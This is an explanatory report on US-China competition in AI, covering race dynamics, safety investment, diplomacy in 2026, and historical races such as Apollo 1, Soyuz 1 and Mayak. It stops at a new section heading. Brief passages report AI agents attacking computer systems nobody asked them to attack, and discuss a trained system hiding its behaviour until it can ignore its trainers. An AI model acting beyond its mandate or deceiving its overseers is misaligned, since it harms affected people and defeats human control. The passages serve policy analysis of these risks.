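# Competition between AI systems built in different countries: race dynamics, safety investment and effects on society

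## Who competes, for what, and how competition could affect safety

International competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry among companies and governments in different countries to build, sell and use the most capable AI systems. Most of it is between the United States and China. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an international survey of the science, reports that 64.5% of the "notable" AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. These figures are a rough guide and measure activity more than quality, because a model can count as notable if, for example, it set a record, drew many citations or users, or cost more than a million dollars to train. Politicians and company heads often call the rivalry a race, and many researchers fear that a race would make developers careless.

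### The competitors and their motives

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, with Meta some way behind. The main Chinese ones are Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. All of them work at or near the level of *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. In March 2026 the top four developers on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, were all American, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. An American developer's closest rival is therefore usually another American developer, and some of the pressure that people attribute to China would exist without China.

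Other countries have smaller programmes. France has Mistral, the only one of the eight developers in Stanford HAI's comparison of Arena scores that is not American or Chinese. South Korea has LG's EXAONE models. Britain has Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, and a government AI Security Institute that tests models built by others. India's government hosted an international AI summit in 2026 and presses for fair access to data and *compute* (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need). The Gulf states mostly contribute money. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX, for example, is a partner in Stargate, a data-centre venture with OpenAI whose backers have pledged $500 billion over four years. None of these countries is close to first place, but American and Chinese companies both want them as customers.

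The US and Chinese governments fund, buy from and restrict AI developers. The US government limits sales of advanced chips to China through export controls. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft, Google Among 24 Firms Joining US AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (2025) reports that 24 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, joined a federal effort to use AI in science and energy in December 2025. An executive order signed by President Trump gives the federal government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their public release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it backs Chinese developers to achieve this.

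Firms and states compete for different things. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of a firm's success. Several firms can survive in one market, and the one in second place can still make a lot of money. Second place is less useful to a government that cares about military power, at least if it believes that the leader could gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to impose terms on all rivals.

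In practice the motives mix. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects a pause in AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This national security argument also supports what Anthropic must do to stay in business, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each motive matters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents industry leaders and policymakers using national rivalry to argue against regulation, which gives firms another reason to talk about it. Governments have mixed motives too. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

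### Market competition, AI race, arms race

People use "race" for at least three situations. In ordinary market competition, companies try to win customers with better or cheaper products, and speed is one advantage among several. An *AI race* is competition in which each side speeds up mainly because it expects a large reward for being first or a large loss from being second. An *arms race* is narrower still and concerns military spending.

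DeepSeek's R1 is a good example of market competition. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the release proved the approach worked, and that competitors turned towards it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which nearly matched the best American model. American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value because investors worried that cheaper training methods would undercut existing businesses. Both companies could have acted this way without expecting a lasting prize for coming first, and the episode suggests that a lead can be brief.

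The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", sets American dominance as the goal, on the theory that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It proposes to speed up AI development by reducing barriers and red tape. On paper, then, the US meets its half of the definition of a race, because its government wants to go faster in expectation of a great reward. The definition also requires a rival that does the same. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are very worried about a race, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, the plan is evidence that one country is racing, with the risk that the other will join in.

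Military spending on AI seems too small to count as an arms race under the definition used in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021). That definition, from the political scientist Michael Wallace, requires two or more nations to raise military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year and arms-race growth above 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. One estimate of American defence spending on AI research and development in 2020 was $5 billion, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Doubling that in a single year would have raised the whole budget by 0.7%, far below Wallace's threshold. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put the share at only about 1%. These figures are crude, since AI can't be counted the way warships can and most private investment doesn't go into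 weapons, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for AI spending to meet Wallace's definition.

In Scharre's view, the competition is better described as a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond. This could lead armies to rush AI systems into service even if their spending doesn't grow abnormally.

Competition for customers gives companies some reason to be careful, because they may lose customers if they sell a faulty product. A competitor that expects to win or lose everything has more reason to accept faults in order to finish sooner.

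### How developers make a model, and what safety costs them

A current AI model is a very large network of numbers, called *parameters* or weights, which a computer adjusts to improve the model's outputs. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other data from across the internet. The model then learns general patterns from those data in a stage called pre-training. Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

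Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but teaches it little about how to respond to users. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers, refuses and reasons. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and reward correct solutions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Much of what users notice about a model, including which requests it turns down, comes from this stage.

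*Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, is a cheaper way to get some of the same abilities. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it helps developers who are behind catch up, even with companies that keep their models closed.

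The developer then decides how to release the model. It can keep the parameters on its own computers and offer access through a website or programming interface, which lets it watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Or it can publish an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Open weights are valuable to researchers and poorly funded companies, but the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

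*Safety investment* is what a developer gives up for safety: computing power, staff, testing time, delayed releases, forgone features. It can come at every stage. A developer can filter out data about dangerous pathogens before pre-training, spend compute and staff on teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and pay people to attack the model before release (red-teaming). Keeping the parameters closed for safety means forgoing some users. A developer can also delay the start of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported such a decision in November 2026. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out what they plan to do as their models grow more capable. Such promises are harder to count, because a company gives up little until its plan forces it to hold something back.

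All of this is hard to measure because much of the work serves both safety and sales. Post-training that makes a model less likely to give dangerous instructions also makes it more pleasant to use. Stanford HAI finds that as the top models converge in ability, competition shifts towards cost and reliability. A company might then spend more on reliability because of its rivals. This is why the definition counts only what a developer gives up, rather than everything it labels as safety.

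### The chain from rivalry to harm

The fear about racing is a claim about cause and effect, with five steps:

1. Rivals are close in capability.
2. Each expects a prize for speed.
3. Each speeds up.
4. Safety investment falls.
5. Risk or harm rises.

A large lead gives a careful developer time for safety work: a company or country two years ahead could stop for a year of testing and still be in front. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, so the United States may not have much time to use this way. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States can't make the risks very small by slowing down on its own, because that would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is nowhere near that long. Lifland concludes that some agreement with China is probably necessary.

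The second step only requires people to expect the prize, whether or not it exists. Arbel and Tokson think this expectation is mostly mistaken, because ideas leak and a faster leader often speeds up its competitors too, but a mistaken government can still order everyone to hurry.

Rushing can reduce safety investment, most simply because testing takes time. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Governments face a similar choice when they believe that other countries are not taking comparable precautions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side cuts safety although both would prefer that neither did. This is usually called a *race to the bottom*. Amodei thinks that there is also a "race to the top", in which recruits choose Anthropic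 for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. Amodei is an Anthropic executive describing the company's own good influence, so some skepticism is warranted. But the mechanism is plausible, and Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

A developer that cuts its testing may be reacting to a foreign competitor, a domestic one or an impatient investor, so such cuts can easily be misread as evidence of international competition. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, the American programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. Scharre uses the case to show what happens when militaries rush, but the pressure came from a schedule and a funding deadline, and no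 foreign rival was involved.

Dropping safety tests does little harm if they wouldn't have caught anything, and Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well current safety practices work in the real world. Faster development can raise risk even when safety spending stays the same, if capabilities grow faster than anyone learns to control them. This is the main argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for *pacing*, which means advancing AI capability more slowly than is possible so that safety work can catch up.

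The gravest potential harm is a catastrophe caused by AI systems that escape human control or by people who use them to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Amodei points to an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. It did little damage, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults. War is a separate danger, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might strike first even if neither side skimps on safety. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore places the remedy for war more in relations between states than in how developers build AI. However, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cautions that arms races do not reliably cause wars, and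 that much depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether the two sides are really reacting to each other.

Competition also has more ordinary effects that reach more people. It may lower prices and widen access, which matters because more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It may also leave hospitals, banks and schools everywhere dependent on a few American and Chinese models, so that a single fault or a foreign government's decision could affect them all. A country that adopts a foreign model also adopts its developer's choices about which political topics the model will discuss and how. Governments can also use AI for surveillance. Anthropic has warned that foreign developers who distil American models can drop the safeguards and pass the abilities on to their countries' security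 services, though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Public statements are the best guide to what officials and executives expect from being first, but the speakers usually want something from their audience, such as a bigger budget or lighter regulation. Historical cases can show whether frightened governments rushed and skimped on safety, but there are few of them, and missiles differ from software in important ways. Mathematical models show which assumptions are enough to produce the chain and which would break it, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments record how people or AI models behave in small artificial races, where the stakes are nothing like the real ones. Measurements of AI systems show how close the rivals are and how well their safeguards hold up. Developers' records of tests, delays and releases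 bear most directly on whether safety investment falls, but companies choose what to publish, and nobody can observe the same company without its rivals. Data on adoption and trade show the effects on prices, access and dependence, though prices can fall for reasons unrelated to a race.

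## Is there a race for dominance? What governments, companies and critics say

American leaders call AI a race more readily than Chinese leaders do. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At a summit in Washington later that month, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to the official Chinese account in People's Daily Online, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Both men had an audience in mind, since Trump was resisting calls for new regulation at home and Xi leads a country that American chip controls are meant to hold back.

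Such statements show which reasons officials expect to persuade people, and outsiders can check whether those reasons are sound. The statements do not reveal anything about classified programmes.

### The argument for racing

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 compared the contest to the space race. It put speed first, though it also proposed research on how to understand and control AI systems. The government's closest public step toward the Commission's idea is the Genesis Mission, the federal effort to use AI in science. Trump's order compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its stated purpose is to speed up research,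 not to build AGI.

The fullest case for racing is older than either government document. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay which predicted superintelligence within the decade and urged the United States to get there well ahead of China. Stripped down, the argument has four premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage.
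2. China is trying to build it first.
3. Coming second would be worse than the risks that racing adds.
4. China would not return American restraint.

The argument for racing depends on all of these premises. If a lead is not decisive, coming second is harmful but not disastrous, and if China isn't trying to get one, the United States has time to be careful. The argument is dangerous because a strategist in Beijing could make it too, with the countries swapped.

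### Would a lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner thought so mainly because he expected AI to do AI research soon. A developer with a model as good as a human researcher can run many copies of it. Those copies build a better model, which builds a better one still, a process researchers call an *intelligence explosion*. Rendall and colleagues, who reply to Aschenbrenner in some detail, think its early stages are arguably visible already because AI coding agents have become important in AI engineering.

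A country whose intelligence explosion began a year before its rival's might end up decades ahead in military technology. Aschenbrenner compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq technologically destroyed one of the world's largest armies and lost only a few hundred soldiers.

But China, unlike Iraq, has hundreds of nuclear weapons. To impose terms on a nuclear power, the country leading in AI would have to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would work, because the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. New weapons also take time to procure and produce, however clever the designer is, and spies can steal the technology. Aschenbrenner complained that American AI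 companies guarded their secrets very badly and wanted them to tighten security drastically, so even by his account a lasting lead depended on protection that did not yet exist.

These objections seem strong if the lead is a few months of ordinary AI progress. They are weaker if there is a real intelligence explosion, because nobody knows what a system far beyond human ability could do to a submarine fleet. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty is a reason for humility on both sides, since someone who can't predict what superintelligence would do also can't be confident that it would win a war.

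### Is China trying to build superintelligence first?

The Chinese government wants to lead in AI. In its 2017 plan, the source of the 2030 goal, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition". The plan's numerical targets are for the size of the industry, with a core AI sector worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion by 2030. In its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, the State Council set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices, which are meant to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet all of these targets without developing superintelligence.

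This fits how outsiders describe Chinese developers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds them competing on other kinds of progress, which it attributes to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies pursue frontier AI with the best chips, while China seeks wide adoption of cheaper open models.

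Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet racing, noting that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied race rhetoric for years and concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, called for attention to both the development of AGI and its risks. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described a path to artificial superintelligence as the company's direction. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in a global AI race. None of this quite refutes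 Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose claim is about a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. A newspaper boasting about China's AI partnerships is not describing that kind of race. Still, Americans are not the only ones who talk about racing.

Two explanations for Chinese developers' focus on cheap, widely used models fit the public record equally well. Their government may not believe in a superintelligence prize, or they may lack the chips to pursue one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours something like the second explanation. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes China as trying to build its own line of chips and probably many years behind. If chips are the obstacle, China might join a race as soon as it has enough of them. Outsiders can't tell from official plans which explanation is right. A secret programme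 would not appear in those plans, although it would need a lot of chips and electricity, which are harder to hide.

American behaviour doesn't fit an all-out race very well either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it. In November 2026, after they wrote, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, but the H200 remained on sale to China under licence.

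The second premise, that China is racing to build superintelligence, is therefore unproven. The public evidence for it is thin, and most of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the claim. China is, however, competing hard for markets, technological independence and influence.

### Is coming second worse than the added risk?

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would let an authoritarian government make its rule permanent, at home and perhaps everywhere. Rendall and colleagues accept that this fear is reasonable, because such a system could greatly help a government coerce and manipulate people. But the comparison also depends on how bad the alternative to Chinese dominance would be.

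Invented numbers can illustrate what the premise requires. Suppose racing raises the chance that the United States finishes first, if there is no catastrophe, from 60% to 80%, but also raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. The chance of a world that China dominates then falls by 20 percentage points, from 38% to 18%, while the chance of catastrophe rises by 5. Racing is worth it only if Chinese dominance is more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If racing adds one point of catastrophe risk instead of five, the threshold falls to about a twentieth. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about racing because their estimates of the added risk differ by a few percentage points, which nobody knows how to measure.

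Rendall and colleagues think the added risks are large and name three: the United States could be overtaken anyway, the race could start a war, and humans could lose control of the AI.

A country that slows down is normally more likely to be overtaken, so the risk of being overtaken is a reason not to race only if, as they believe, China is not yet racing. In that case, American haste could provoke a contest that need not have happened and that the United States might lose.

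The danger of war comes partly from the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities. Two governments can look at the same AI programmes and each conclude that it is ahead, so both may enter a crisis expecting to win. A race would also push armies to automate decisions and leave people less time to think. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the launch of nuclear weapons, and a weaker state losing ground might want something similar. Taiwan increases these risks because it produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and China and the United States already dispute its status.

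Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power to stop it from developing superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might not end a rival's programme. Yet the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion in a rival country might frighten a government more than the missiles in Cuba did.

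Loss of control is the danger least like those of past arms races, because both sides could lose. Because post-training rewards behaviour, developers can't be sure why a system behaves well. One that has learned to please its trainers may act differently once it is powerful enough to ignore them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would reduce safety investment, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

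Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by pausing for safety work when the dangerous moment comes. He argued that Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

The main disagreement is probably over whether the United States could reach superintelligence first and use its lead to make the technology safe. China would have to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be disarmed without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants dominance but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the right goals. They add that an American monopoly could empower a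 dictator in the United States. A government that has told its public for years that any delay would hand victory to China will also find it difficult to announce one.

### Would China return restraint? The diplomacy of 2026

In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write that Washington fears China would catch up if America slowed down, while Beijing fears that slowing down would leave China further behind. Trump has argued against regulation on similar grounds, saying it could let China overtake the United States.

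Nevertheless, the two governments talked about AI a good deal in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and were due to meet again in Miami in December. Between meetings, the tone was often bad. When Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower AI development and continued chip restrictions on China, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. That same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

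The Washington summit produced an agreement to hold regular talks on AI, in addition to the channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the official texts side by side, and the American one calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" while the Chinese one calls them an "AI Dialogue". The difference is small, but it shows why it is useful to compare both governments' versions of any agreement.

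Trump's position varied. In Washington he stressed the importance of continuing the dialogue but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent then said in early November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global AI regulation. These positions are compatible if Trump wants private arrangements with Xi and no international rules, but they are not a settled policy.

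The most substantial promise, that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI, is also the least certain. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to it. In the Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, but no military agreement is mentioned. The leaders may have agreed on it privately, or Bessent may have turned a general phrase into a specific commitment. The incident channel is similarly vague. Public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

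China has meanwhile been building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The founding members Xinhua names are Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, which suggests that the organization may at first gather countries around China's approach to AI rather than restrain the leading developers. It may well be both a sincere offer of cooperation and another form of competition.

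None of these agreements requires either country to slow down. They show that Washington and Beijing can cooperate when doing so barely slows them, which is evidence against the bleakest version of the fourth premise. No one knows whether China would match an American restraint that required real sacrifice, because the United States has not offered one. Zhang and Du think the two countries can start with narrower matters, such as containing cyber incidents that involve AI before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Both countries have an interest in that even if they distrust each other completely. A limit on training superintelligence would be much harder because each side would have to check that the other was complying, and Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms could eventually let people build dangerous systems on widely available hardware.

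### Race talk as a cause of racing

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that calling AI development a race is risky even if nobody is racing. They argued that talk of winners and losers makes governments insecure, makes dialogue look like weakness, and gives developers an excuse to cut corners. A real race would increase these dangers, and a victory would create others because the winner would hold a great deal of unchecked power.

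Talk of a race can bring one about. American officials announce that they must dominate AI, Chinese officials hear a plan to hold China down and invest more, and the Americans take that investment as proof that they were right. Some of this has plausibly happened with chips. The Chinese commentators that Asia Times follows largely agree that more American restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. However, the restrictions on chips had more effect than the rhetoric. China also set its goal of leading in AI by 2030 back in 2017, well before most of the American speeches, so the rhetoric is more likely to have intensified the competition than to have started it.

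Talk of a race is also useful to companies. Rendall and colleagues say much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats, as American officials did with the supposed missile gap of the Cold War. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta would benefit from faster American innovation.

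Companies can use the fear of losing to China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and blamed Western cynicism and regulation. At the time, Nvidia wanted to sell China more chips. When executives draw whichever conclusion suits their own business, their agreement that there is a race adds little evidence that there is one, though their interest in the claim doesn't make it false.

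### What the public and researchers want

A poll suggests that most Americans would accept slower AI development to keep safety rules, although politicians who promise to win the race sometimes imply that voters want speed. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States. Of these, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development, even with fewer rules. Most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people apparently want both safety and the lead, but the question did not make them choose between the two, and it did not mention China, the rival that is supposed to make speed necessary.

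In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults with a starker question. In that poll, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or at all, and 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns against racing, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the result is in the same direction as that of a poll whose sponsor has rather different priorities.

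AI researchers are more divided than the public about how fast AI should advance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 study by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Yet about 70% wanted safety research to get more priority. AI has since advanced much faster than most of them expected, so their answers may have changed.

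Comparable evidence from China is weaker. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos recruits online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about products rather than the speed of AI development, and a person who likes AI assistants may still want the government to be careful with superintelligence.

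## What earlier races between states show

People who want the United States to race on AI often invoke the Manhattan Project and the space race, perhaps because the United States won both. Inquiries, declassified files and later historians have revealed much about what the racers skipped to go faster and how wrong they were about each other. These cases help explain how haste does harm, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because people mostly remember the races that ended badly.

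### Two space accidents in 1967

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon before the end of the decade, largely because the Soviet Union was ahead in space. On 27 January 1967 three American astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, died when a fire broke out in their sealed Apollo capsule during a launch rehearsal. The capsule was filled with pure oxygen, and the fire, probably started by an electrical arc, spread through flammable material in the cabin. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and the pressure of the fire held it shut.

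The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed complacency more than the deadline in its report *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, although NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen-rich air. The earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules had used pure oxygen without trouble, and the committee found no other explanation for why hundreds of trained people, including astronauts, missed the danger. Even the slow hatch reflected a concern for safety, because engineers had feared that a quick one might open by accident in space.

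The schedule did matter, though. James Webb, who ran NASA, told the Senate committee that some improvements in the redesigned capsule used knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the Apollo 1 fire but could not apply "without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of flammable material. It is unclear whether NASA had put off this change for lack of time, but if so, the deadline helped the fire spread. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy added a statement that NASA must never treat the 1969 target date as immutable. In *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's historians respond to the charge of "speed above safety" by saying that schedules were not the whole story. That seems right, but schedules may still have been part of it.

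Three months later the Soviet Union lost a cosmonaut, and the evidence of haste is much stronger in that case. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, a history based on Russian archives and memoirs, describes three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft. The first ship failed to orient itself for re-entry and was lost, the second blew up its launch pad, and the third came down with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the Soviet designers still recommended going straight to a crewed flight. NASA had by then flown ten Gemini missions during a period when no Soviet cosmonaut flew. Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 in April 1967 and died when the main parachute jammed in its container and the backup tangled with the drogue, the small parachute meant to pull the main one out.

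According to the official inquiry, the pressure difference between the cabin and the thin air outside had squeezed the parachute container. None of the three test flights could have exposed this fault, because two ships never got as far as a landing and the hole in the third let the pressure even out. One fully successful uncrewed flight would have had a good chance of revealing it, which makes Soyuz 1 an unusually clear case of a skipped test that would have been worth doing. However, drop tests had not revealed the problem, and even the three officials who objected to the launch were not worried about the parachute.

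The Space Review attributes the decision to pressure to end the two-year gap, the approach of May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution, and a system that discouraged dissent. Only the first has much to do with the Americans. Vasilii Mishin, the chief designer, said in 1990 that officials had always hurried the engineers, but he denied that deadlines had caused any errors, though he had a reputation to protect. RussianSpaceWeb reports from Mishin's notes that Komarov himself had pushed for a quick move to crewed flights, so the pressure didn't come only from above.

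Both countries then stopped flying people for well over a year. NASA's first crewed Apollo flight slipped from February 1967 to October 1968 while engineers replaced the hatch and stripped out flammable material. By May 1967 NASA had raised its estimate of the programme's total cost by $472 million, about 2%. NASA still reached the Moon in July 1969. Countries in a race can evidently slow down after a visible disaster and still win, though in this case the rival had stopped too.

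### The plutonium plant at Mayak

Unlike the astronauts, who had volunteered, most of the people harmed at Mayak, the Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, had no part in the race. In September 1957 an underground tank of radioactive waste overheated and exploded, throwing off a concrete lid of about 160 tons. The tank's cooling system had failed, and according to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, the plant had left it unrepaired for a considerable time. The historian Kate Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that the plant had no plan for a nuclear emergency. Soldiers told farmers to bury their contaminated crops, and children did this work with bare hands. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009) report in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* that the authorities eventually evacuated about 10,200 people.

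Brown traces Mayak's dangerous practices to its first years, when managers on a tight budget rushed to end the American nuclear monopoly and cut corners on training, worker safety and radiation monitoring. Security officials also kept workers from learning how the materials could harm them. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, workers' average external radiation doses were around 200 milligrays a year or higher until 1953 but have not exceeded 5 in the last 20 years. Between 1949 and 1951, the plant also poured most of its liquid waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from.

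The explosion itself is harder to attribute to the race. By 1957 the Soviet Union had had the bomb for eight years, and the managers who left the cooling system broken may simply have been negligent. The American plant at Hanford is a useful comparison because it had the same purpose under a different political system. According to a review of Brown's book *Plutopia* in Physics World, Hanford and Mayak each released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over four decades. The 1957 explosion released about 20 million. So Soviet mismanagement can't be the whole explanation for the contamination, and the explosion caused only a small part of the damage. Both plants worked in secrecy for a military customer, which may have mattered as much as speed. The public learned little about the explosion until the dissident biologist Zhores Medvedev published a book on it in 1979.

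### A race against a rival who had dropped out

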